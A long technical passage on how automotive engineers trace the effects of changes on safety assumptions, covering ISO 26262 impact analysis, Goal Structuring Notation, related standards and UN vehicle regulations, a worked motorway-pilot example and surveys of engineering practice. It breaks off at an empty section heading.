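Eclipse S-CORE's form for new features has a section where contributors record which ideas they rejected and why. According to the project, these entries preserve the thinking behind the final version and stop people from proposing the same idea again. A carmaker could use this section almost unchanged for decisions about assumptions. The ASIL field would need more work, because it offers only "QM" and "ASIL B".

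In practice, people fill in such forms unevenly. Eclipse S-CORE's *Guideline* uses a real request, number 168, as its example. The request is to modify the interface of an ASIL B component. It lists the affected requirements, architecture and detailed design, but the section on how to carry out the change is empty.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Links between requirements show what depends on what, but not why anyone believes that the requirements together make a car safe. *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment* (Birch, Rivett and colleagues, 2013), written mostly by people who worked in the car industry, describes a supplier presenting a carmaker with a long list of requirements linked to the safety goals. Long question-and-answer sessions then reveal that the reasoning "only exists in the heads of the engineers", and often turn up undocumented assumptions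 as well.

Birch and colleagues use the example of an electric car that accelerates by itself while manoeuvring among pedestrians. They rated this S2, E3 and C3, which gives ASIL B. The safety goal is that acceleration must not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than one second. They record the reason for this threshold, which is that below it the driver can still brake to a halt before hitting anyone. The safety goal therefore depends on an assumption about drivers that is missing from its wording.

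They set out this reasoning in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing arguments that researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published by a British club for safety engineers, defines six main elements. For the motorway pilot, they might look like this:

| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
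| Goal | Rectangle | G-5: a failure of the main computer does not cause a collision with a stationary car |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Show that the backup channel takes over in time and brakes hard enough |
| Solution | Circle | Report on track tests with deliberately injected faults |
| Context | Rounded box | Divided motorways, up to 60 km/h |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A-12: the detection range is longer than the stopping distance |
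| Justification | Oval marked J | Why 6 m/s² is a cautious figure for the brakes |

A goal is a claim, and a solution is a reference to evidence. Context sets the scope of a claim. An assumption is a statement that must be true for the claim to hold. SCSC defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A justification explains why the engineers chose a claim or an approach, without changing the claim's meaning.

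Two kinds of arrow join the elements. "SupportedBy" runs from a goal to the strategy, smaller goals or evidence beneath it. "InContextOf" runs from a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. An assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument under that goal, so engineers do not have to repeat it at every level. If the assumption fails, all of that argument may be affected.

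SCSC points out that documenting an argument in a GSN diagram does not make it true. Birch and colleagues add that engineers sometimes use GSN where a table would be clearer, and that some safety cases do little more than restate ISO 26262.

### Finding the damage and repairing it

Engineers can search a GSN graph when something changes. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 1999) sets out a procedure for this search, with a damage phase and a recovery phase.

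In the damage phase, engineers first have to notice that something has challenged the safety case, which can be difficult. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The safety argument relies on the assumption that drivers react to the buzzer, but drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex if it sounds too often, making the assumption false without any change to the train.

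Engineers then mark the requirement, piece of evidence or context that the change has challenged, and trace the effects. A challenge to a goal or to evidence casts doubt on the claims above it, anything below it and its stated context. A challenge to context or to an assumption casts doubt on the goal it belongs to and on everything beneath that goal, which inherits the same context and assumptions. The doubt can then spread upwards again from each of those elements.

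These deliberately pessimistic rules identify anything a change could affect, and an engineer then decides which of those items are actually affected. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each "no impact" decision, since a wrong decision can hide the consequences of a change.

In the recovery phase, engineers ask whether they can weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. They may also have to change the design. They repair the argument from the highest damaged claim down until it connects to evidence again. A repair can damage another part of the argument, so they trace its effects in the same way.

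Kelly and McDermid apply this to a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, which must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and tests measured 2.4. If engineers later discovered a flaw in the analysis tool, the analysis would no longer count as evidence, but the tests would still support the claim with a margin of 2.6 seconds, so the claims above it would not be affected. The engineers could accept the weaker argument or rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone because it absorbs the change.

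They acknowledge that a goal structure does not contain every dependency between pieces of evidence. For example, if new data change a component's failure rates, the fault tree that uses those rates also changes, and engineers have to record that link elsewhere. They also found tool support vital for all but trivial cases. Their evidence consists of worked examples, which show that engineers can follow the procedure, but not whether it helps them miss fewer effects.

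### Keeping the argument valid after launch

Kelly and McDermid call for routine monitoring in service but do not specify which measurements should cast doubt on which claims. Loba and colleagues address this in their three-phase life cycle for the safety arguments of automated vehicles. In the baselining phase, a team starts from an argument template that fits many vehicles. In the evolution phase, the team adapts the template to its own vehicle by removing what does not apply and adding what is missing. The continuous maintenance phase begins when the vehicle enters commercial service.

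The last phase relies on safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold attached to a claim. Loba and colleagues give the example of an automated truck that drives between logistics centres and must not operate in heavy snow. One claim is that the truck recognises heavy snowfall correctly, and a suitable indicator is how often it fails to do so. If the rate crosses the threshold, the team looks for the cause.

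If the original threshold, or an assumption behind it, was badly chosen, the team can recalibrate it. If the truck is driving in snow it cannot handle, the team has to restrict the ODD or change the sensors, and then alter the argument itself. If the problem also exposes a gap in the general template, the team corrects the template too, so that the gap does not carry over to the next project.

Recalibration is the risky option, because moving a threshold is much easier than changing a sensor and also stops the alarm. Requiring a change request for it, with a rationale and an independent reviewer, would be sensible. The life cycle is still a proposal with one small example. Loba and colleagues list a fuller trial, on a deployment-ready argument, as future work.

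### A worked example: from 60 to 130 km/h

The manufacturer of the invented motorway pilot now wants it to drive at up to 130 km/h. All identifiers, dates and figures are illustrative. The change request needs the five entries that ISO 26262 prescribes:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CR-204 |
| Date | 9 March 2026 |
| Reason | Customers want to use the pilot in free-flowing traffic |
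| Description | Raise the maximum speed in the ODD from 60 to 130 km/h |
| Starting configuration | Baseline 4.2, with software 4.2.0, the 80 m front sensor and HARA version 6 |

The maximum speed is one of the limits of validity in A-12, so the analyst checks that record early. In the worst case, the main computer fails just as a stationary car comes into view. The car carries on at full speed until the backup channel reacts, and then brakes:

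distance needed = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 16.7 m/s | 36.1 m/s |
| Distance covered during the 0.5 s reaction | 8.3 m | 18.1 m |
| Distance covered while braking at 6 m/s² | 23.1 m | 108.7 m |
| Distance needed | about 31 m | about 127 m |
| Assumed detection range | 80 m | 80 m |

The speed slightly more than doubles, but the distance needed to stop quadruples, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A-12 is now false. A car that first detects the obstacle at 80 m would hit it at about 85 km/h. Even with no fault and an instant reaction, the car would need 109 m to stop, so the problem also belongs in the ISO 21448 analysis of nominal performance.

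The higher speed also changes the HARA, because it raises the severity rating. The hazardous event is that the car fails to brake for a stationary vehicle. At 60 km/h the team rated it S2, E4 and C3, which sum to 9 and give ASIL C. At 130 km/h a fatal crash is likely enough for S3, which raises the sum to 10 and the ASIL to D. Another team might have chosen S3 even at 60 km/h. Its ASIL would then have been D at both speeds, and it would have found a problem only through the distance calculation.

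Starting from the speed limit, the analyst follows the impact arrows. This search includes the "verifies" links.

| Round | Artefact | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-12, detection range exceeds stopping distance | False: 127 m needed, 80 m available |
| 1 | H-07, no braking for a stationary vehicle | S2 becomes S3, ASIL C becomes D |
| 2 | SR-40, sensor detects a stationary car at 80 m | Needs a longer range |
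| 2 | G-5, computer failure causes no collision | Unsupported until the team has new evidence |
| 2 | SG-2, safety goal for H-07 | Same wording, now ASIL D |
| 3 | FR-21, backup channel brakes within 0.5 s | Same time limit, now ASIL D |
| 4 | BC-3, design of the backup controller | Built to ASIL C, so the supplier must reassess it |
| 4 | T-88, stopping test from 60 km/h | Would still pass, so the team must repeat it from 130 km/h |
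| 4 | M-08, message on the driver's display | No impact: the message does not depend on speed |

The search stops when there is nothing new to find in a fifth round. Without the links, an analyst would probably still have thought of the sensor and the stopping test. The backup controller is easier to miss because the only change is to the ASIL three links away, and the controller's code, time limit and test results are the same as before.

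The project manager and the safety manager meet on 27 April. They first consider keeping the old sensor and restricting the context to speeds of up to 100 km/h. The car would then need 78 m, which fits within 80 m. They reject this because the margin is too thin. If braking fell from 6 to 5.8 m/s², the car would need slightly more than 80 m. They accept the request on condition that the car gets a new front sensor with a range of 160 m. They assign the sensor to the perception team and the backup controller to its supplier, both with a deadline in November.

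The new sensor is a repair, so the analyst repeats the search with it included. It has a longer range than the old sensor but a narrower field of view, so it may detect a car cutting in from the next lane later. The analyst therefore adds a new assumption, A-31, about how early the side sensors detect such cars, with its own limits and monitoring signal.

When the work is finished, the team writes the change report:

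| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Changed | Speed limit in the ODD, A-12, HARA, sensor, backup controller, stopping tests, safety case |
| New | A-31, detection of cars cutting in |
| Versions | A-12 from 1 to 2, HARA from 6 to 7, software from 4.2.0 to 5.0.0, all in baseline 5.0 |
| Planned deployment | 1 February 2027, new cars only, because older cars lack the 160 m sensor |

Version 2 of A-12 gives a range of 160 m and a maximum speed of 130 km/h. In the rationale, the team notes that this range would be just sufficient with braking as weak as 4.6 m/s² and records the rejected 100 km/h option.

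### Two years later

In 2029, the manufacturer wants to offer the pilot in a delivery van. The van has the same sensor, software and speed limit, but its backup brakes achieve only 4.5 m/s² when it is fully loaded. By then, the safety manager who approved CR-204 has left.

An engineer who has the links can quickly trace the brake specification to A-12. That assumption is valid only for braking of at least 6 m/s², so it does not cover the van. The rationale gives the absolute minimum as 4.6 m/s², and a quick calculation confirms that the van would need 163 m, 3 m more than the sensor provides. The engineer can also see that the earlier team rejected a lower speed limit only because it left too little margin with the old sensor. A limit of 125 km/h would reduce the distance the van needs to 151 m, so the option is worth reconsidering.

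Without the links, the engineer would still have the requirement for a 160 m range, the test reports, the ASIL D rating and the approval of CR-204, all of them correct. But nobody would have recorded that the 160 m depends on the brakes, which are in another department's specification. The engineer might think of the connection, or find a former colleague who remembers it. Otherwise the team might not recheck the range, and the van could still pass every check they did repeat.

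Jaradat, Punnekkat and Bate observe that changes often come years after a system enters service, which makes it harder to know which parts of the safety argument they affect. An engineer can redo the arithmetic, but will find it much harder to reconstruct which alternatives the team considered, what it thought was out of scope and how much margin it believed it had. To make a past decision recoverable, the record needs to include this reasoning as well as the result, and the baseline has to preserve the exact versions the team was looking at.

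### Where the links fail

The search finds only assumptions that somebody has written down. The calculation for the motorway pilot uses a braking deceleration of 6 m/s², which implicitly assumes a level road. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², and the distance needed at 130 km/h rises from 127 to 136 m. The new sensor is still adequate for that distance. But if the ODD is later extended to mountain motorways, no link will lead engineers back to the calculation, because A-12 does not mention slopes. Kelly and McDermid write that recognising the effects of a change then takes a lot of "detective work". Reviewers can reduce the problem by asking under what conditions each number in a calculation would be different, although they will think only of conditions they know about.

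Links also become outdated. S-CORE catches one form of this by flagging linked requirements and tests for review when a requirement changes. It would not catch a link that still points to the old control unit after a team moves the backup braking function to another one, because both linked documents still exist and neither has changed since its last review. An engineer under time pressure can also clear a warning without reading the text it refers to. If the sensors on customers' cars get dirtier than expected, only the monitoring signal can reveal that A-12 has become false.

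The opposite problem is having too many links. If every artefact has impact links to three others and none overlap, following them for four rounds reaches 120 artefacts, and six rounds reaches 1,092. Real links overlap, so the growth is slower, but a list of several hundred items is still too long to review carefully. The literature review *Safety Case Maintenance* found that existing methods flag more elements than a change affects, and that companies still did the work by hand.

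Jaradat and Bate, in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, warn against judging changes by size, because the elements of a safety case depend on one another so heavily that a seemingly minor change can have a major effect. More precise links are a better way to shorten the list than ignoring small changes. If the speed limit is linked to row H-07 rather than to the whole HARA, the analyst has one item to check instead of every hazardous event. Recorded margins also help, since an analyst can stop at a claim that still holds with some margin left. Researchers have also built tools that shorten the list automatically. Removing an item by any of these methods is a judgement that the change does not matter there, and the written reason gives a later engineer a chance to find the mistake if that judgement is wrong.

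## What other standards and vehicle regulations add for automated driving

Engineers can trace only what someone has analysed, and an ISO 26262 analysis covers only some of what an automated vehicle relies on. The standard excludes nominal performance, so it does not cover an assumption such as "the network recognises a motorcycle at night" when the camera and computer work as designed. The HARA also depends on a list of driving situations short enough for engineers to go through. Becker and colleagues used 48 for lane centring, but an automated driving system (ADS) encounters far more. If engineers describe a scene by ten properties, such as weather, light and traffic density, with four possible values each, there are more than a million combinations.

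### Why the HARA suits automated driving poorly

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* that the HARA in ISO 26262:2018 does not directly suit an ADS. They accept its purpose, which is to produce a set of safety goals so complete that an item meeting all of them is functionally safe. The standard requires a written argument that the set is complete, with the most independent kind of review. For an ADS, they consider the number of situations "virtually infinite" unless the ODD is very limited, which makes that argument very hard to write.

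Exposure ratings are a deeper problem because an ADS's own design affects how often it gets into dangerous situations. In a conventional car, the brake controller does not decide where the car goes, so engineers can estimate exposure from statistics on how people drive. An ADS can reduce its exposure by slowing down before a blind junction or leaving a longer gap. An engineer who uses an exposure rating to derive requirements for the ADS therefore risks circular reasoning, because the rating depends on the design those requirements will shape.

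Warg and colleagues illustrate this with a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is a hazard with a human driver, who expects the car to brake harder. An ADS can account for a known fault by driving more cautiously. If its general instructions treat braking above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it will rarely need much more than 4 m/s² anyway.

The comfort limit then becomes a safety assumption. If a later release raises it to make the car feel brisker, the car will need to brake hard more often. This change can bypass the HARA as easily as a change to the thirty-second monitoring limit can.

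Warg and colleagues also object that a HARA applies the same frequencies everywhere. Snow depends on the season, and pedestrians run into the road more often on some streets than on others. A single cautious figure can make the car needlessly slow, so they would rather let the ADS use data for its current place and time.

### A budget for incidents

Their alternative is a quantitative risk norm, which limits how often each class of harm may occur. Engineers first choose the classes, for example light injury, severe injury and death, and set a maximum frequency for each. They then divide all possible incidents into types so that every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one type. Each type becomes a safety goal with its own maximum frequency. The goals are sufficient if, for every class of harm j:

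f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < F(j)

Here f(j,k) is how often incidents of type k cause harm of class j, and F(j) is the limit for that class. The example below uses invented figures to compare one class, severe injury, with a limit of 10 per billion hours of driving.

| Incident type | Allowed per billion hours | Share causing severe injury | Severe injuries per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
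| Car hits a pedestrian at up to 10 km/h | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| Car hits a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Any other incident | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Total | | | 9 |

The total is below 10, so the goals pass for this class. The team would repeat the sum for the other classes. Warg and colleagues also allow classes for less serious incidents, such as bodywork damage or forcing another driver to brake hard.

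This helps when a product changes often, because the safety goals do not depend on how the car avoids incidents, so a new driving strategy leaves them intact. The goals still rest on other assumptions, such as the 5% share for slow collisions. That share depends on who gets hit, and it may be too low if a robotaxi service expands into a district with many frail pedestrians. Warg and colleagues also expect teams to keep analysing scenarios and failures when they design the safety concept, and they leave open which frequencies society should accept.

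Meeting the risk norm is also hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that an incident occurs at most 10 times per billion hours, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million hours without one. That would take 10,000 cars more than three years of driving around the clock, and the software would change many times in that time. The evidence therefore has to come largely from analysis, simulation and less serious incidents. The risk norm is a proposal, so a team that uses it and claims compliance with ISO 26262 has to justify the tailoring.

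### Voluntary standards for performance, data and other road users

ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/TS 5083, IEEE 2846 and UL 4600 each cover part of what ISO 26262 leaves out. No general law requires carmakers to follow them, but a customer can make them a contract requirement.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise from a system's nominal performance. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) attribute these hazards to gaps in the specification, performance limits and foreseeable misuse. A triggering condition, such as low sun on worn lane markings, turns such a weakness into dangerous behaviour. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Teams then try to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known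 and unknown.

A list of triggering conditions is in effect a list of situations in which assumptions about perception fail. Retraining a network can make the list out of date because, as Patel and colleagues note, a network may behave inconsistently even with similar inputs. A scenario that the network handled safely before may be hazardous for the retrained one.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) addresses AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), it covers the quality and coverage of training and test data, the monitoring of AI behaviour while the vehicle runs, and adaptation based on real-world data. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a dataset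 lifecycle that runs from data requirements through safety analysis to maintenance and is meant to find gaps in the data that could affect safety.

Developers who train a network on a set of images assume that those images resemble the roads the car will meet. Retraining may change millions of parameters at once, and an engineer can't read those changes like an edited line of code, so the training data is often the best record of what the developers were trying to change.

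ISO/TS 5083 (2025) is a technical specification for whole automated driving systems, mainly at Levels 3 and 4, and also covers their operation after launch. Chen and colleagues describe it as an overarching document that builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for vehicles in which the driver is no longer the fallback. It treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety evidence and validation.

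Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the self-driving company Wayve, still think it is difficult for standards alone to justify an end-to-end system, which uses AI for the whole path from sensor data to driving decisions. They favour safety cases that include "defeaters", recorded counterarguments that the team must answer or accept as remaining risk. For a retrained network, a useful defeater would be "The new training images include few motorways in low sun", because it keeps the doubt visible beside the claim it could undermine.

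IEEE 2846 (2022) sets out which assumptions about other road users a model of safe driving should include, such as how hard the car ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might walk. It leaves the values to others. These values can greatly change the gap a car must keep. Suppose two cars are travelling at 130 km/h, and the rear one can brake at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. If its developers assume that the front car also brakes at no more than 6 m/s², a gap of 18 m is enough. If they assume 8 m/s², the gap has to be 45 m. If the assumed value is recorded under a named parameter, engineers can at least check it against traffic data.

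UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers safety cases for autonomous products. Its main contribution here is the safety performance indicator, a type of measurement that Loba and colleagues attach to claims about their automated truck. An indicator for A-12, the motorway pilot's assumption about detection range, might be the share of stationary vehicles that customers' cars first detect at less than 150 m. If the share exceeds its threshold, the team has reason to doubt the assumption before a crash occurs.

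The European Commission has tested more general indicators on SHRP2, an American collection of recordings of everyday human driving. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary of the October 2026 presentation on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes papers on vehicle regulation. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A manufacturer could use such indicators to detect that its fleet is coming closer to crashing, but they would not identify which assumption had failed, so indicators tied to particular claims are still necessary.

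### Software updates under UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 has been in force since 2021. Manufacturers must comply with it to get type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model, in places that apply the regulation, including the European Union and Japan. The United States does not use type approval.

A manufacturer needs a certified software update management system. Before each update, it must assess and record whether the software affects an approved system, adds or alters a function, or affects another system the vehicle needs to operate safely. It must also identify the target vehicles and confirm the update is compatible with their last known configuration. This goes further than the change report in ISO 26262, which requires only a planned deployment date.

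The regulation links software to approvals through an identification number called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of a UN regulation. The manufacturer keeps a register for each number, listing the software versions relevant to that approval, so an inspector can compare a car's software with what the authority approved. Other regulations apply the same idea to particular systems. For example, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver-assistance systems, has its own section on software identification.

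The number has to change if a software modification leads to an extended or new approval. It can stay the same if the manufacturer concludes that an update has no such effect. Because the manufacturer makes this initial judgement, the check has the same weak point as the impact analysis in ISO 26262. A register can also list accurately which network is in each car without including any of the assumptions the network's developers made.

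### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

The UN has also written rules for automated driving itself, and its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for them on 24 June 2026. The rules are set out in two texts with largely the same technical content. One, a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, binds the countries that apply it. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm Covington, describes the Global Technical Regulation as a non-binding template that each country can choose to adopt.

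The binding text was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News (2026) reported after the vote that it would take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave the date as January 2027. The official United Nations notice (2026), issued on 30 July, supports the later date. It still lists the text as a draft, with the number 185 in brackets. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption. The earliest possible date is therefore around 30 January 2027.

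Under Regulation 185, a manufacturer will have to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It will also need a safety management system, a safety case and a process for monitoring vehicles in service and reporting significant events. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these three requirements than on strict tests with pass marks. This gives the approval authority a reason to ask about assumptions, because a safety case depends on them in a way that a braking test on a track does not.

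Some of the detailed duties come close to requiring a record of assumptions. The manufacturer must describe how it selected scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. An amendment proposed in June to the global text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require it to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. For example, if a simulator renders low sun poorly, the manufacturer should record that limitation before anyone uses the simulator's results to approve a retrained network.

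The guidance on applying the rules is unfinished, with adoption planned for March 2027. A European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would require manufacturers to analyse every occurrence after deployment, but not to implement every fix they identify. They would weigh the consequences of the problem against the impact of the change. This is sensible, since a fix can break something else, but it makes the recorded reason for leaving a problem unfixed as important as a change report. The UK has also found requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment instructions.

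Manufacturers and authorities may not yet know how to monitor automated vehicles well, even where monitoring is a legal duty. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described in-use safety assessment in April as "conceptual, not yet operational".

Rules for automated vehicles currently differ by jurisdiction. The European Union already has binding rules for fully automated vehicles, which require a safety management system and the reporting of data from vehicles in use. China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. In the United States, NHTSA is consulting on updated voluntary guidance until July 2027.

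### One retrained network, many records

The fictional motorway pilot, which now drives at up to 130 km/h, shows how these texts fit together. Its maker finds that customers' cars are slow to detect motorcycles at night, so it retrains the perception network with 50,000 extra night images. The new network detects motorcycles sooner, but in low sun it detects stationary lorries only at 140 m, down from 160 m with the old network. The team does not test for this because it regards the release as a change to night driving.

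On a dry, level road the car needs 127 m to stop, so it still has enough room. After rain, when it can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 148 m. The old network left a margin of 12 m in that situation, and the new one leaves the car 8 m short.

| Text | Record for the retrained network | Would it reveal the loss in low sun? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Change request, impact analysis, change report | Only if the analyst reaches A-12 and orders a test | No |
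| ISO 21448 | Triggering conditions and new test results | Yes, if low sun is on the list and the team tests it again | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Dataset and model versions, analysis of gaps in the data | Possibly, if the analysis covers daylight too | No |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Updated safety evidence for the whole ADS | Possibly, through wider validation | No |
| IEEE 2846 | Assumed behaviour of motorcycles | No | No |
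| UL 4600 | Safety-case claim, indicator and threshold | Yes, once enough cars have driven in low sun | No |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software identification, affected systems, target vehicles | No | Where countries apply it |
| UN Regulation 185 | Updated safety case, in-service reports | Probably only after a significant event | From early 2027, where countries apply it |

The IEEE 2846 entry is easy to overlook. The old network often mistook motorcycles for cars, so the planning software applied its assumptions about cars to them. Now that the network tells the two apart, the developers need separate assumptions about how motorcycles behave, because they can slip between lanes.

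Much of the paperwork overlaps because ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800, Regulation 156 and the safety management system under Regulation 185 all involve assessing what the new network affects. The company also identifies versions in its ISO 26262 baseline, its dataset records and its RXSWIN register. A single change record could serve all of these purposes if it keeps the assessments separate. "No effect on the type approval" is a legal conclusion, and a safety engineer who copies it into an impact analysis as "no effect on safety" may end the safety assessment too early.

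None of these texts provides a common identifier that connects an assumption to all the records about it. The data team can document its new images, the approval department can register the software, and the safety team can file its impact analysis, while A-12 still gives a detection range of 160 m. The company can fix this itself by citing A-12 in the dataset analysis, the change request and the fleet indicator. The dataset analysis would then have to cover detection range in every kind of light, including low sun.

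It is also unclear how much a network can change before an authority should examine it again. The UN drafting group lists "system updates and thresholds" among the items for its next phase, with proposals due by January 2029. The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system that would cover data, model development, change control and monitoring, and would avoid the need to re-approve model updates. Frequent updates would be hard to manage if each one needed re-approval. However, an outside examiner who looks only at the company's processes might find them all in order and miss that nobody had tested the new network in low sun.

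End-to-end systems make the problem harder. Japan has asked the group to consider them separately, citing how hard it is to see why they make their decisions and to find root causes after an accident. Engineers can measure the detection range of the motorway pilot's perception network and compare it with A-12. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking may produce no separate detection to measure, so its developers would have to test the same assumption through the behaviour of the whole car.

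## What surveys and interviews with engineers have found

Standards and regulations describe how engineers should analyse a change, and researchers have used questionnaires and workplace interviews to find out how engineers do it in practice. They have learned much more about requirements than about assumptions, and some of the most useful answers come from outside the car industry.

### A survey across 16 industries

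*An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (2016), by de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, reports a 23-question survey of people who provide, check or request safety evidence, meaning the artefacts that help to show a system is safe. The survey ran from November 2013 to January 2014. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal contacts, and kept 97 of 129 responses. The respondents worked in 16 industries and 28 countries. Of these, 35 worked in aerospace and only 13 in the car industry, too few to draw separate conclusions about cars. Because the respondents volunteered, they may care more about impact analysis than their colleagues do.

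Survey respondents reported how often a change to each type of evidence had led to an impact analysis, how often changes elsewhere had affected that type, and how much of the analysis people did by hand. The first two columns of figures below combine the answers "most projects" and "every project".

| Type of evidence | Led to an impact analysis | Affected by changes | Analysis fully manual |
|---|---|---|---|
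| Requirements | 62% | 45% | 40% |
| Source code | 54% | 49% | 32% |
| Safety analysis results | 54% | 42% | 41% |
| Results of manual checks, such as reviews | 41% | 51% | 56% |
| Safety cases | 40% | 48% | 56% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 36% | 30% | 68% |

The percentages are based on projects rather than individual changes, so a respondent who analysed one requirement change per project and another who analysed five hundred could both have answered "every project".

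In the survey by De la Vara and colleagues, 21 of 73 respondents said that changes had affected safety cases in few projects or none. The researchers had expected this to happen more often, because a safety case refers to so many other documents. Perhaps engineers finish most changes before the safety case cites the documents involved, which would fit the report by Loba and colleagues that much of the car industry leaves the safety case until the end. The changes may also not have mattered to the safety argument, or companies may not have been keeping their safety cases up to date. The survey data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

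Respondents also rated 13 possible problems. These were the six most common:

| Problem | Met in most or every project |
|---|---|
| Insufficient tool support | 50% |
| Difficulty estimating the effort a change needs | 47% |
| Vast number of artefacts to trace | 41% |
| Links too coarse to show the consequences | 38% |
| Too few links to show the consequences | 37% |
| Difficulty determining the effect on safety | 33% |

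Only 16% said that links were often too detailed, which supports linking assumptions to single rows of the HARA.

Poor tools were the top problem, but when 76 respondents suggested improvements, 51 asked for better information, such as guidance, training and traceability, and only 27 mentioned tools. Experienced engineers reported the problems only slightly less often than newcomers, so a company can't count on experience alone to solve them.

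### Assumptions get the least help from software

When an assumption or operating condition changed, 49 of 72 respondents worked out the consequences entirely by hand, for example by reading documents and asking colleagues (last row of the first table). That was the highest share for any of the 14 types of evidence in the survey. Only 14 of 84 respondents named any tool they used for this work, compared with 45 for traceability records. De la Vara and colleagues find this worrying and point to the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which they attribute to poor management of changed assumptions.

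The survey also found that respondents who often had to analyse changes to assumptions tended to do the same for changes to safety analyses, with a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. One would expect this if safety analyses depend heavily on assumptions, but the correlation does not show that any particular change to an assumption was carried through to the right analysis.

The 30% figure for assumptions affected by changes is harder to interpret. Assumptions may be more stable than requirements, or engineers may check them less often. The questionnaire also combined assumptions with operating conditions, so some respondents may have been thinking of a permitted temperature range and others of how drivers behave. It also asked about written specifications, so it would have missed changes to assumptions that teams never wrote down, such as "the driver is watching the road".

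There is even less evidence about rationale. One respondent complained that links came without explanations, which made it hard to tell whether a change undermined the original justification. Another wanted engineers to better document scope, assumptions and the likely effects of future changes. De la Vara and colleagues also cite an earlier survey in which Babar and colleagues concluded that recording the reasons for a design can help engineers find what a change affects. These findings support including a rationale field in a record such as A-12, but they do not show how many companies keep one.

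### Fifty to a hundred hours a year

The best source for estimating the effort involved is an interview study at a company that makes industrial control systems, not cars. Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) interviewed 14 engineers in Sweden and India for *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*. The engineers' product dates from the 1980s, has more than a million lines of code and must comply with IEC 61508, the standard from which ISO 26262 was adapted.

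Borg and colleagues estimate that a developer at the company they studied spends 50 to 100 hours a year on impact analysis, based on one analysis a week at one to two hours each. Individual answers varied far more than this range. Three interviewees said an analysis took one to two hours on average, four said four to six hours, three said one to two days, and two said less than an hour. At four to six hours each, weekly analyses would take 200 to 300 hours a year. But one senior engineer thought that a typical developer analysed about 20 bug fixes a year, and the company's rule of thumb was four hours for a normal one, which gives 80 hours a year, within the published range.

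Part of the disagreement is about what counts as impact analysis. Developers have to reproduce and understand a fault before they can list the effects of fixing it, and one developer said this work would take almost as long without the formal analysis. Some of the hours in the safety budget would therefore be needed anyway.

Interviewees most often mentioned motivation as a challenge, because developers did not see why they had to do such thorough analyses. Information overload came second. The three most senior engineers said that the number of documents and the links between them made the system hard to understand as a whole. One recalled having to "hunt down key people" to ask about dependencies, without always getting an answer. Interviewees struggled with requirements, specifications and tests, but none described effects on source code as a major challenge.

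On the company's report form, developers record which code, documents and tests a change affects, among other details. None of the form's 12 questions, as Borg and colleagues reproduce them, is about whether an assumption still holds. A developer could therefore complete the form correctly for a change to a thirty-second driver-monitoring limit without considering drivers.

### Trace links in car companies

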